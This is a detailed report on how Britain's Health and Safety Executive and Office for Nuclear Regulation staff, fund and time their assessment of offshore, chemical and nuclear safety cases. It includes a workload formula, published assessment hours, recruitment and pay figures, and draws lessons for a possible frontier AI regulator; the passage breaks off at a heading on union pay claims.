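# Staffing and funding the regulators that assess safety cases, and what a frontier AI regulator would need

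## What a safety case regulator does, and how HSE and ONR are organised

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough in a specific setting. The company that runs the activity writes it. In Britain, a company needs a safety case, or something close to one, before it can run an offshore oil platform, a large chemical works or a nuclear reactor, and a public regulator examines it. In such a system, called a permissioning regime, the activity may not start or continue until the regulator has accepted, licensed or consented to it. British regulators call the company legally responsible for the hazard and its safety case the dutyholder.

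Two regulators do most of this work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Britain's workplace safety regulator and covers offshore installations and chemical sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers nuclear sites. How they staff and fund the work is also relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A regulator that approved safety cases for these models would have the same basic problem of judging technical arguments from companies that know their systems far better than any outsider does.

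### What the regulator's decision means in law

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of an offshore production platform must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before operations begin, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case. The minimum notice is three months for mobile drilling rigs and other non-production installations. The company must show in its safety case that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and put in place, or will put in place, suitable measures to control them. It must also show that its management system, including its handling of contractors, is adequate to keep it within the law.

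Acceptance means that the regulator finds this demonstration adequate. HSE still holds whoever creates the risk responsible for the hazard. The dutyholder must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and material revisions need a new acceptance, as do plans to dismantle a fixed platform. The regulator can also order revisions. If it rejects the revisions it receives, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. Each installation therefore creates assessment work for as long as it exists.

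Onshore, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Sites with the largest quantities, called "upper tier" establishments, must produce a safety report, which serves much the same purpose as an offshore safety case. Its legal effect is weaker, because the operator of a new site needs only to have received the regulator's conclusions on the report, not its acceptance, before starting construction and again before starting operation. COMAH regulation 22 gives the regulator a "reasonable period of time" to communicate its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibit operation. According to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the threshold for a prohibition is evidence that the site's safety measures are seriously deficient.

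This difference affects who bears the consequences when the regulator is short of staff. An offshore operator cannot start until the regulator accepts its safety case, so a slow regulator holds up the company. The same is true of a new chemical site. But an existing chemical site keeps running while its five-yearly revision waits to be assessed, so the delay affects the neighbours instead, who live beside a plant whose latest safety report the regulator has not yet checked.

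ONR regulates nuclear sites through licences. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains that each site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 carries 36 standard conditions, which give ONR six "primary powers": specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. ONR can use these powers to set a hold point, a stage in a project that the licensee may not pass without ONR's permission. Disobeying a primary power is an offence.

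ONR finds these powers inflexible for everyday use, and often unnecessary. It therefore relies a good deal on "derived powers", which come from the licensee's own procedures. The licensee writes into its arrangements that it will not take certain steps without ONR's agreement, which ONR then gives or withholds. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but if a licensee ignored one, ONR would consider using a primary power or other enforcement. As a result, ONR makes many decisions of different sizes over the life of a plant, and has some choice about which steps deserve its attention. It typically advises licensees to allow three months for each decision.

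Some of these decisions come well before any radioactive material is on site. ONR may put hold points on construction so that a company cannot close off safer options early and then argue, once part of the plant is built, that changing the design would cost too much for the safety gained.

### Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen and the creation of ONR

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Cullen also wanted a single offshore regulator with its own specialist inspectorate. By 1992 HSE had an Offshore Safety Division. The division's chief executive reported on the draft safety case regulations in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*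 (Barrell, 1992), and remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government look at the gaps in existing controls. The present offshore regulations also followed an accident, as they implemented a European directive that came after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

Britain's nuclear regulator used to be part of HSE. After a 2008 White Paper on nuclear power, Tim Stone carried out a review for the energy secretary and recommended an independent governing body for the regulator. *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review by the then Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), reports that the government first set up an interim agency within HSE, and that ONR became a separate public corporation in 2014 under the Energy Act 2013. BEIS says this independence matters because ONR needs to be able to obtain and manage its own resources, and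 because it needs protection from undue influence, since the government that oversees it also promotes nuclear power.

For twelve years, ONR's sponsor in government was the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no stake in nuclear energy. The 2022 review listed this separation as one of the things that reinforced ONR's independence. In July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship would pass to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero on 1 August, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

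### Why goal-setting law needs more expert staff than checklist law

British safety law mostly sets goals. HSE says the Health and Safety at Work Act sets out what dutyholders must achieve and lets them decide how. The central duty is to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". When a company has done this, the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, a company must take a further precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

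An imaginary fire wall between a gas compressor and the living quarters on a platform shows how this changes the assessor's job. Under checklist law, a rule sets the wall's fire rating, and an inspector can check the wall's certificate against it in minutes. Under goal-setting law, the operator may propose a lighter wall together with a water deluge and a faster shutdown system. The assessor then has to decide whether the fire model behind the proposal is credible and whether the deluge would still work after an explosion. It is harder still to work out what the company left out. For example, moving the compressor might be even safer, and then somebody has to judge whether the cost of moving it would be grossly disproportionate.

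ONR tells its inspectors to take a particular interest when a licensee departs from relevant good practice, tries something novel, has not compared its options properly, or seems about to rule out options that could have reduced the risk later. An inspector who does not already know what good practice looks like, or what the other options were, will not spot any of these warning signs.

Besides deep expertise, a regulator needs some competent staff in every discipline its safety cases draw on, even in a year when few cases arrive. HSE's *Offshore topics* includes corrosion and materials, electrical and control systems, fire and explosion, human factors, moorings and stability, structures, and wells. A single safety case can involve most of these, and a good corrosion engineer is little help in judging whether a well will blow out. The regulator's minimum size therefore has little to do with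 the number of companies it regulates.

Two practices keep the regulator's workload manageable. First, under ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023), inspectors examine only a targeted, risk-informed sample of the evidence. Second, companies arrange independent checks. Offshore, the dutyholder must have an independent and competent verifier examine the parts of the installation on which safety depends, and must consider any reservations the verifier has before submitting the case. Both practices save time but do little to reduce the expertise the regulator needs, since choosing the right sample takes judgement.

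This argument rests on the nature of the task, and it has limits. Checklist law also needs experts to write the rules and keep them up to date, but they work out the requirements once for the whole industry, whereas an assessor under goal-setting law has to make a new judgement for each case. British law also sets specific requirements for some high-risk work and substances, so it is not purely goal-setting. Still, the argument seems sound for a technology that changes quickly, because rules for it go out of date. HSE values goal-setting law partly because it leaves companies free to innovate, but the regulator's staff then have to be able to understand what the companies are doing.

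### Who does the work inside the regulator

At ONR the lead inspector runs the job. They talk to the licensee before the formal request arrives, work out what the licensee wants to do and what the main hazards are, decide whether a hold point is necessary, and choose which specialists to consult. Inspectors who engage too early or too often can compromise ONR's independence and leave the licensee believing that ONR has accepted a draft. The lead inspector is also responsible for getting the final legal document right, and a second inspector independent of the job checks it.

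Specialist assessors, whom both regulators usually call specialist inspectors, judge the part of the case within their own discipline and advise whoever makes the decision. Under HSE's offshore procedure, shown in its *Framework Diagram* (2021), an assessment manager coordinates the topic specialists and combines their findings into a recommendation, a case manager oversees the whole assessment and approves the recommendation, and a decision maker checks that the assessment was adequate and rules on the case. HSE's *Delegated Authority* (2018) reserves acceptance for people who permanently hold certain senior posts. Someone temporarily filling a higher grade may approve a specialist's report but may not accept the case. A regulator with plenty of engineers can therefore still be held up by a shortage of people authorised to accept cases.

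HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024) treats assessment as beginning when the safety case arrives and ending when HSE has communicated its findings to the dutyholder. It counts discussion of a particular case before submission as inspection, along with visits to check that the platform matches its description in the case. Figures for "assessment" alone will therefore understate what a safety case regime costs to run.

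As well as inspectors, a regulator needs corporate staff to handle legal work, finance, human resources and IT. ONR's history suggests that overlooking them when designing a regulator is a mistake. BEIS found that ONR's corporate functions were either shared or poorly resourced when it separated from HSE in 2014, and that it was still building its own eight years later. ONR inherited a working body of nuclear inspectors, but a new regulator would have to build its inspectorate and corporate functions at the same time.

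### HSE's divisions and the environmental regulators

Within HSE, the Energy Division handles offshore installations, and the Chemicals, Explosives and Microbiological Hazards Division (CEMHD) handles chemical sites. Each division makes decisions jointly with the separate bodies responsible for environmental protection in Britain, because an accident that kills workers may well also pollute a river or coastline.

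HSE and the Secretary of State are jointly the legal decision maker for offshore oil and gas. In practice, HSE works with the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning, part of the government's energy department, and together they form the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. HSE alone is the legal decision maker for the newer businesses of carbon storage and offshore hydrogen. At COMAH sites, HSE acts jointly with the Environment Agency in England, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency in Scotland or Natural Resources Wales in Wales. At nuclear COMAH sites, ONR takes HSE's place.

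Joint decisions bring in expertise that neither partner would want to duplicate, but they also make a company answer to two sets of officials about one plant. HSE says that the COMAH partners coordinate their work partly to limit requests for information. The government wants to go further in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025 recommended a lead regulator model as a first step towards a single UK Commission for Nuclear Regulation, and ONR has begun to implement that model.

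Whatever the hazard, the people in charge of a safety case regulator must first estimate how much work the safety cases will bring, including the revisions and reviews that follow the first acceptance. They can then decide which people to employ and in which disciplines, what expertise to buy in because they need it too rarely to keep it on the payroll, and who pays. In Britain, the regulated companies largely pay.

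## How to estimate the work of assessing safety cases

A regulator can estimate its workload by multiplying the number of safety cases it expects by the hours each one takes, then adding the hours for inspection and for the general work of running the regime. HSE publishes figures for much of this calculation, although some are more than ten years old.

For a single type of case, such as a new drilling rig or a revised report from a chemical site, the calculation is:

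Hours per case = (T × h) + (R × Q × q) + M

Hours per year = (N × hours per case + I) × (1 + v)

The terms mean:

- T: the number of specialist topics in the case, such as structures or fire and explosion
- h: the average hours a specialist needs to read, check and write up one topic
- R: the number of rounds of questions to the company
- Q: the number of topics that raise questions in each round
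- q: the hours it takes to write one topic's questions and judge the answers, per round
- M: the hours of managing the case, from the first check to the final decision
- N: the number of cases of this type in a year
- I: the hours of inspection and investigation in a year
- v: overhead, meaning the hours of supporting work for each hour on cases and inspection

A regulator with several types of case calculates N × hours per case for each type, adds up the results, and then adds I.

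Overhead is the easiest term to count twice. HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (2025) counts work as overhead if HSE cannot attribute it to a particular site and function, and HSE recovers the cost through its hourly rates. A budget that multiplies hours by rates like these already includes overhead, so v should be set to zero. An estimate of staff numbers still needs v, because it has to include the people who write guidance and train new inspectors.

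### An offshore assessment, day by day

HSE's offshore procedure ends by day 180 for a production installation and by day 90 for a non-production installation (such as a drilling rig), a material change or a dismantling plan.

On day 0 the company uploads its case to an online portal. Between days 2 and 15 the assessment manager carries out an initial review, and HSE returns the case if it has little prospect of acceptance. Dealing with a bad submission takes the least work at this stage because no specialist has started reading it.

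If the case passes, the assessment manager writes instructions on what each specialist should assess. The specialists have ten working days to say whether they agree. They must then keep to the agreed scope, and they do not have to reassess anything HSE has accepted before. This is probably the main reason a revision takes less time than a new case. A revision can still take a lot of work if the change affects many topics, as a new process plant on an old platform might.

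The specialists start reading on day 16, and each fills in an assessment guide for their topic. A specialist who finds a problem writes an "assessment issue" for the company to answer. The assessment manager and the specialist's own team manager must both approve the issue before it goes to the company. Each issue therefore takes the time of at least three people, and an estimate of q that covers only the specialist's time will be too low.

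The company has until day 59 to respond on the shorter timetable, or day 104 for a production installation. Specialists can send back an inadequate response. Around the middle of the process, the assessment manager reviews progress and may ask for a later decision date if issues or answers are late. The case manager and then the company must agree to the new date.

On the shorter timetable, specialists finish by day 80, the assessment manager makes a recommendation by day 85 and the decision maker rules by day 90. For a production installation, the deadlines are days 170, 175 and 180. If assessors disagree, they first try to settle it by discussion. If that fails, HSE has the case manager start a formal independent review, which adds to M. After the decision, the company revises its safety case to reflect the answers it gave.

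These dates matter as well as the total hours. On the shorter timetable, the first reading must be finished by day 40, which gives each specialist about 25 days to do it. A case may need only a few days' work from the regulator's one expert on mooring systems, but that work has to be done within those 25 days. Cases for two drilling rigs arriving in the same week could overload that expert, even in a year when the regulator as a whole has hours to spare.

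### How the chemical sites differ

COMAH assessments follow a similar course, but with looser deadlines. The law requires only a "reasonable period". For revised reports, HSE aims to tell the operator the outcome within four months, or six if the changes are more significant.

Assessors do most of the examination at a desk. If an assessor decides a site visit is necessary, HSE records the visit as inspection. HSE says the time needed to assess a report depends on whether the report is new or a modification, on the hazards, and on how complex the information is. Requests for further information add time, which the operator also pays for.

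Two regulators read each report, and the environmental regulator's hours fall less than HSE's when the site is simple. HSE's *Charging for COMAH Activities* (2010) gives the hours for three reports, including one on an oil refinery and one on a group of warehouses. HSE spent 996 hours on the refinery and 142 on the warehouses, about a seventh as many, while the environment agency spent 90 and 46, about half as many. The agency seems to have a fixed amount of work to do on any report, so an estimate that scaled its hours in line with HSE's would leave it short of staff for small sites.

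### What HSE's published hours show

HSE publishes these figures to help companies predict their bills. The offshore examples come from HSE's guide to offshore charges and the COMAH examples from its 2010 guide. The table leaves out the environmental regulators' time.

| Installation or site | Regime | People present | HSE assessment hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unattended gas platform | Offshore | Up to 12 | 133 |
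| Agrochemical warehouses | COMAH | Up to about 25 | 142 |
| Deep-water drilling rig | Offshore | About 90 | 281 |
| Petrochemical plant | COMAH | Up to 287 | 511 |
| Pair of linked oil platforms | Offshore | About 80 | 629 |
| Floating production unit | Offshore | 35–40 | 814 |
| Oil refinery | COMAH | About 350 | 996 |
| Novel cylindrical production and storage vessel | Offshore | 47 | 1,110 |

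The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, so an average per safety case is of little use unless the mix of cases stays the same from year to year. The number of people at risk is a poor guide to the hours needed. The drilling rig has about twice as many people on board as the cylindrical vessel, but its safety case took a quarter of the time to assess.

Complexity and novelty seem to matter more. The cylindrical vessel took 36% longer than the more conventional floating production unit. Its unusual shape doesn't account for all of the difference, because it also stores oil on board and transfers it to tankers. At the chemical sites, the hours rose with the size of the report, which had one volume for the warehouses, seven for the petrochemical plant and ten for the refinery. But the ten-volume report took only seven times as long as the one-volume report, which suggests that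 part of the work is the same for every report.

HSE warns that its examples may not be typical and that its effort depends on the quality of the submission. The five offshore examples also date from July 2015 or earlier, since that month's edition of HSE's guide gave them with the same hours.

Safety cases have probably grown since then. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) reported a general feeling among companies and inspectors that offshore cases were still growing and becoming less usable as a result. The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025 found nuclear safety cases disproportionately large and complex, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

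### Sampling in proportion to the hazard

Assessors sample the evidence by choosing the claims that matter most to safety and tracing each one to the calculations or test results behind it. They read the rest less closely. The sample should be larger when the hazard is more serious or the design is less familiar.

Regulators apply the same principle to inspection. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) explains that HSE inspects more often and in greater depth when installations are more hazardous or operators have poorer records. At 12 former Magnox nuclear power stations, where industrial hazards have come to outweigh nuclear ones, ONR will now concentrate on the licence conditions most relevant to decommissioning instead of on all of them.

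Sampling saves less time in practice than in theory. A specialist has to read much of the case to decide what to sample, so longer cases take more time even if the sample stays the same size. Staff also need the confidence to leave things out. ONR aimed to show in 2025/26 that risk-informed targeting was an integral part of its practice, but reported that it had not met this goal. It had built a way to measure the policy's effectiveness, but feedback from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which carried out the 2025 review, showed that it had more to do. Anyone planning a new regulator should be wary of a low estimate of h that depends on assessors sampling well from the first day.

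### A worked example of 300 hours

The following case is illustrative. It totals 300 hours, close to the 281 that HSE gives for a drilling rig, but the breakdown is invented because HSE's example gives only a total.

Suppose the case involves eight topics. Each specialist spends 8 hours getting to know the case and writing up the findings, and 20 hours checking a sample of the evidence, so h is 28 and the first reading takes 224 hours. Four of the topics raise questions, which take 8 hours per topic and add 32 hours. Managing the case takes 44 hours. The total is 300 hours, or about 41 working days at the 7.4 hours a day that HSE's figures imply.

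| Version of the case | Change from the basic case | Total hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | None | 300 | – |
| Second round of questions on the same four topics | 32 hours of specialist work, 8 of management | 340 | 13% |
| Sample twice as large in four topics | 4 × 20 hours | 380 | 27% |
| Larger sample in four topics and a second round | 80 + 40 hours | 420 | 40% |
| Sample twice as large in all eight topics | 8 × 20 hours | 460 | 53% |

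With these numbers, the depth of sampling affects the total far more than an extra round of questions does. A regulator with 60 such cases a year would need 18,000 hours for the basic version and 27,600 if it doubled the sample in every topic. The difference is about six full-time people, assuming each works 220 days a year, before allowing for training or other supporting work. So a regulator cannot settle its staffing until it has decided how deeply to sample each case.

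A second round of questions disrupts the timetable more. On HSE's 90-day schedule, the company may take until day 59 to answer the first round, and specialists must finish by day 80. That leaves the specialists three weeks to read the answers, ask further questions, wait for a reply and write up their conclusions.

Unclear requirements can cause extra rounds even when the company is competent. The 2015 offshore regulations required each company, for the first time, to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* reports that companies and HSE had many difficulties agreeing on what a compliant policy looked like. The companies paid for this back-and-forth through the regulator's charges. A new regulator should expect similar difficulties with almost every requirement it sets.

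### How many cases to expect

HSE's count of completed offshore assessments varies a great deal from year to year:

| Year | Offshore safety case submissions assessed |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 132 |
| 2018 | 134 |
| 2019 | 84 |
| 2020 | 85 |
| 2021 (provisional) | 57 |

The average is 98, but HSE assessed more than twice as many cases in 2018 as in 2021. A regulator staffed for the average would have been about a quarter short in 2017 and 2018. Those two years were probably busy because companies had until the summer of 2018 to bring existing installations under the 2015 regulations.

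Most of the safety cases in an established regime are revisions. From 2016 to 2024, Australia's offshore safety regulator assessed 126 new safety cases and 650 revisions, which were 84% of the total (NOPSEMA, 2025). In 2024 it assessed 15 new cases and 76 revisions. A forecast that counts only new installations would therefore miss most of the submissions, though not necessarily most of the hours, since new cases take longer.

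The workload peaks at the start of a new regime, because every existing installation needs a safety case at about the same time. HSE faced this after Piper Alpha. According to Barrell, it began consulting on its proposed safety case regulations in February 1992. Operators of existing installations had to submit their cases by November 1993, and HSE had until November 1995 to accept them. HSE therefore had less than two years' notice, and then two years to assess the whole industry under rules that nobody had used before.

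Waves of submissions also recur when safety cases must be reviewed at fixed intervals. Many chemical sites had to submit their first COMAH safety reports by February 2000, so their five-yearly reviews fell due together in February 2005, with a larger group due a year later. A regulator can reduce these peaks by staggering the first deadlines.

The move to the 2015 offshore regulations is a rare case where a forecast of this kind of wave can be compared with what happened. Before the change, the team setting up the new offshore regulator estimated the charge for assessing each part of the extra material. The total was about £9,400 per installation, including about £3,100 for emergency response arrangements and about £3,000 for the management system. The team expected 386 installations, and so about £3.6 million in charges.

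HSE found that 320 installations actually made the transition, at an average cost of about £8,100 each, or £2.6 million in all. Around £0.6 million of the £1 million overestimate came from expecting too many installations. There were fewer than expected partly because oil and gas production declined and companies took old platforms out of service. The other £0.4 million came from overestimating the cost of each assessment, though the estimate per installation was rather good for a first attempt.

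However, some cases cost well above the average, at several tens of thousands of pounds each. The forecast also got the split between the two regulators wrong. It gave 80% of the work to HSE's assessors and 20% to the energy department's environmental assessors, whose share turned out to be about a third. Their cost per installation was therefore over 40% higher than forecast, even though the overall forecast was too high. A regulator that makes this kind of error can have too few people in one discipline even if it has enough in total.

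HSE also noticed that assessments took less time as inspectors and companies became familiar with the new requirements. The hours from a mature regime are therefore too low for estimating the work of assessing the first cases in a new one. HSE does not say how quickly the times fell. Its inspectors had already been assessing offshore cases for two decades, so people who had never assessed one would presumably have more to learn.

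Even in an established regime, companies decide when to submit. ONR planned to begin assessing Westinghouse's AP300 reactor in 2025/26, but Westinghouse did not confirm a start date. In the same year, Rolls-Royce Submarines changed its timetable for a revised site licence at its nuclear fuel plant. ONR had to defer both pieces of work. When this happens, specialists can switch to other work, but only if some is waiting in their discipline.

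### Inspection and accidents

Inspection, the term I in the formula, can take more staff time than all of assessment. According to HSE, an average offshore inspection takes each inspector about 10 working days, and a typical team has three inspectors, so one inspection takes about 30 days of staff time. HSE carried out 114 offshore inspections in 2021, which would have taken about 25,000 hours at that average. The 57 safety cases it assessed that year would have taken about 17,000 hours at 300 hours each, and 300 is probably too high because most of the cases were revisions.

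Much of this time goes on follow-up. HSE told offshore operators of 752 failures to comply in 2021. Under its inspection procedure, a company has 28 days to respond to the inspector's letter, and the inspector has another 28 to review the response. Inspectors need evidence that the company has fixed an issue, not just a plan to fix it, before they can close it, and they review open issues every six months. HSE also records the five-yearly reviews of accepted offshore cases as inspection, which increases I further.

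Investigations are harder to plan for. HSE began 66 offshore investigations in 2021, and says such work seriously disrupts its planned programme. Some investigations are minor, but HSE spent 1,114 hours investigating one oil refinery fire, more than the 996 hours it spent assessing a refinery's entire safety report. The same specialists often do both jobs, so a regulator whose staff are fully booked with assessments will miss its deadlines when an accident happens, unless I includes some spare hours.

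### The upper extreme: a new reactor design

A generic design assessment (GDA) is a review of a reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. ONR carries it out with the environmental regulators, in up to three steps of increasing depth. The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, took about five years, from January 2017 to February 2022. ONR started on Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor in 2022 and was still working on Step 3 in March 2026, when it expected that step to continue throughout the following year.

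Those dates give the duration but not the hours worked, so estimating the hours requires an assumption. If a GDA kept ten specialists busy full time for five years, it would take about 81,000 hours, more than 70 times as long as the largest offshore case in HSE's guide. The figure of ten is invented, and may be low for a job that covers every discipline in reactor safety. Even so, the example shows why a regulator should plan for very large cases one at a time. One more or one fewer would change its expected workload by more than any improvement in its estimate for ordinary cases would.

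ONR has some ways to limit the work. A company can stop after Step 2, the fundamental assessment, and do the more detailed work later. GE Vernova Hitachi completed Step 2 for its small reactor in December 2025, and Holtec did so in March 2026. ONR is also working with the American and Canadian regulators so that the second country to assess a design does not have to repeat everything the first one did. This could reduce h considerably, provided the design is the same in both countries and ONR's specialists understand the foreign assessment well enough to rely on it.

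### Could AI tools reduce the hours?

Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR ran a funded programme of AI pilots in its regulatory work. It used a secure test environment to assess the benefits and risks and to help its senior managers decide what to adopt. In the same financial year, it gave all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

ONR also used AI to help simplify its technical guides for inspection and assessment, and reports that this cut their length by 36% on average. This is encouraging, but the formula uses hours of work, and ONR's figure measures only the length of the guides. Shorter guides should save assessors some reading, but assessors spend much of their time on the company's submission, and shorter guides do not make the submission shorter or its fire model easier to check.

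This is weak evidence that AI saves assessor time, but the saving could still be large. The pilots lasted seven months and ended in March 2026, and AI models have improved a lot since then. Current models could probably speed up tasks such as finding contradictions between the volumes of a safety case, or comparing a revision with the version that HSE accepted. To measure the saving, a regulator could have some specialists assess a case with the tool and others assess the same case without it, then compare the problems each group found and the hours each spent, including time checking the tool's output.

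AI could also add to the regulator's work. Companies and their suppliers can use it to speed up engineering design and safety analysis, though Nuclear Engineering International reports that many of the uses they are exploring remain at the pilot stage. If safety cases take less work to write, companies may send longer ones and revise them more often, which would raise both h and N. Until somebody has measured these effects, it is prudent to show any saving from AI as a separate assumption and to calculate staffing both with and without that saving.

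## How to recruit, train and keep specialist assessors

ONR employed an average of 658 full-time equivalent staff in 2025/26, ten fewer than the year before. Probably more than a third of them work in support roles and do no assessment, so anyone using ONR as a model for a new regulator should count its assessors separately.

ONR had 654 staff in October 2022, 409 of them regulators and 245 support staff, according to its *Salary Bands and Role Descriptions* (2023). The split was almost the same in June 2021, at 411 and 243, according to ONR's *Inspector roles and pay* (2021). If the split still held in 2025/26, about 410 of the 658 staff were regulators. A ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament gives a similar figure of 408 inspectors.

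Of the 409 regulators in 2022, 313 were nuclear safety specialists in the three main inspector grades. Most of the others worked on security, fire, ordinary workplace safety or safeguards (accounting for nuclear material). Nuclear safety itself covers several disciplines, including civil engineering, radiological protection, human factors, and chemical and mechanical engineering (ONR, 2026). So even a regulator with 313 safety specialists may have only a few dozen in any one discipline.

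HSE's Energy Division has around 140 professional engineers and scientists, according to HSE's 2026 job advert *Offshore Process Engineering*. HSE's chemicals division, CEMHD, has around 300, according to HSE. Not all of them assess safety cases. The Energy Division, for example, also covers pipelines, mines, diving and renewables. When HSE created the division in 2013, it combined 107 FTE offshore inspectors with 24 from gas and pipelines and 11 from mines, Energy Voice reported. The total of 142 was about the same as today's. If three quarters of the division's specialists still work on offshore installations, that is about 105 people.

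| Regulator or division | Specialists | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 410 | 2022 share of regulators, applied to 2025/26 staff |
| HSE chemicals division | About 300 | HSE job advert |
| HSE Energy Division | About 140 | HSE job advert, 2026 |
| Offshore specialists within the Energy Division | About 105 | 2013 share, applied to the present total |

### Hiring people from industry

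Both regulators mostly hire people with years of industry experience and then teach them to regulate. For its 2026 offshore vacancy, HSE wanted a chartered engineer with a chemical engineering degree and practical experience equal to that of a process technical authority, the engineer a company relies on for the technical standards of its process plant. The candidate needed to have gained this experience in an operational role offshore and led or supported an investigation into a serious incident.

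These requirements are demanding, but they suit the job because someone who has helped run a platform is more likely to notice what is missing from a safety case.

The requirements also leave HSE with few candidates, and the working conditions reduce the number further. The inspector must pass an offshore medical and survival training, and spend two or three nights offshore six to eight times a year. HSE offers the post only full time and will not sponsor a visa for it.

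HSE is also looking for only a few people. It wanted two for this role, according to its *Specialist Inspector* advert, and three for a team that checks risk assessments at chemical sites, according to its *HM Specialist Inspector* advert. In both adverts, HSE invited experienced people to "retrain" as inspectors. It can keep good candidates it has no post for on a reserve list for up to 12 months, so it doesn't have to start again when somebody leaves.

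ONR recruits in much the same way. In 2026 it was looking for experienced specialists in probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different combinations of failures are (ONR's *Nuclear Safety Inspector* advert). It was also looking for experienced human factors professionals (ONR's *Help shape the safe future of the UK's nuclear industry*).

ONR has relaxed its entry requirements for nuclear safety inspectors but tightened them for security inspectors. It had trouble recruiting nuclear safety inspectors, so over several years it began to accept equivalent experience in place of formal qualifications in every nuclear safety discipline. A 2016 comparison with the market led ONR to raise security inspectors' salaries by 14%, and it then required new security recruits to have a degree-level qualification and belong to a professional body. Accepting equivalent experience seems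 the safer way to widen the pool of candidates, provided the regulator tests their judgement at interview, because it is hiring them mainly for their judgement.

### Turning an engineer into a regulator

An experienced engineer who joins HSE usually knows the technology but not the law, which they need because HSE inspectors can take enforcement action and may have to give expert evidence in court. New specialists therefore enrol on HSE's Specialist Training Programme. According to HSE's *HM Specialist Inspector* page for process safety recruits, the programme combines e-learning, online tutorials and face-to-face workshops, and recruits must complete a legal assessment.

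HSE asks part-time recruits in process safety to be flexible about their hours during their first two years because of their training. It is therefore sensible to plan on recruits needing two years before they can work alone. They can do useful work under supervision much sooner, and those who have written safety cases for a company will presumably learn to assess them faster.

ONR runs its training through an in-house academy. In 2025/26 its staff used 277 different courses, and 95% of staff attended at least one led by an instructor. Of those who did, 89% agreed that the instructor-led courses developed knowledge and skills useful in their daily work. These figures don't show whether the training improves staff's assessments. ONR could test this by giving inspectors a sample safety case with known flaws to assess before and after a course.

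ONR also updated its regulatory competence framework, which sets out what its regulators need to be able to do now and in future. It had not finished analysing training needs across the organisation, but it had reviewed some priority areas, including the development programme for inspectors and report writing for staff who assess new reactor designs. A new regulator should probably write a framework like this before it recruits anyone, because it can also use the framework to decide whom to look for.

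ONR spent £1.3 million on training and conferences in 2025/26, or about £2,000 per FTE. But most of the cost of training is probably the salaries of trainees who are not yet fully productive and of the experienced staff who supervise them. The National Audit Office estimated that training made up 25% of costs in HSE's Chemicals Regulation Division, which was expanding to take on work after Brexit. That estimate, cited in Prospect's *HSE under pressure* (2023), may be a better guide to the full cost.

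The time needed for training limits how fast a regulator can grow. Suppose a regulator has 400 inspectors and 6% of them leave each year, which is close to ONR's turnover for all staff. It needs 24 recruits a year to stay the same size, so about 48 people, or 12% of its inspectors, are in their first two years. To grow by 10% a year as well, it needs 64 recruits in the first year and about 70 in the second. By the end of the second year, nearly 28% of its inspectors are in their first two years. A new regulator has a harder problem, because at first it may have nobody experienced in assessing safety cases to supervise the recruits.

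Prospect, a union that represents HSE staff, reports that in the divisions that inspect factories and building sites, HSE had more than nine qualified inspectors for each trainee in 2013 and fewer than two in 2022. Those inspectors don't assess offshore safety cases, but a specialist team would also have fewer experienced staff for each trainee if it had to replace many people at once.

### What the regulators pay

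The published salaries differ widely, even within HSE.

| Post | Year | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| HSE process safety inspector, onshore | 2025 | £52,563–64,890 |
| HSE process engineering inspector, offshore | 2026 | £73,335–77,003, plus a supplement of up to £10,000 |
| HSE offshore well inspector | 2013 | From more than £87,000 |
| ONR median, all staff | 2025/26 | £87,184 |
| ONR upper quartile, all staff | 2025/26 | £107,842 |

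ONR's median pay of £87,184 includes support staff, so a typical inspector earns more than that. If support staff make up about 37% of the total and nearly all earn less than inspectors, the median inspector's pay is around the 69th percentile of the whole organisation, which is between £87,184 and £107,842 and probably towards the upper end. The wage bill fits this estimate. In 2021/22 ONR spent £46.6 million on regulators and £13.0 million on support staff, including employer contributions, or roughly £114,000 and £53,000 per head.

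HSE's onshore and offshore process safety posts suggest how much the offshore industry pushes up salaries. Both need process engineers who understand major accidents, but the top of the onshore range, from HSE's 2025 *HM Specialist Inspector* advert, is more than £8,000 below the bottom of the offshore range a year later, even before the supplement. HSE would have little reason to pay offshore engineers so much more unless it was competing with oil companies and their contractors for them.

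Salaries alone understate what HSE offers. It contributes 28.97% of salary to a defined benefit pension, which is £21,245 a year at the bottom of the offshore range. With the full supplement, the package comes to about £104,600. Assuming a private employer pays 8% into a pension, it would need to offer a salary of about £97,000 to spend as much on the same person. Not every candidate values a pension at what it costs the employer, though, and an engineer with a large mortgage may prefer the cash.

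### The union's case that HSE pays too little

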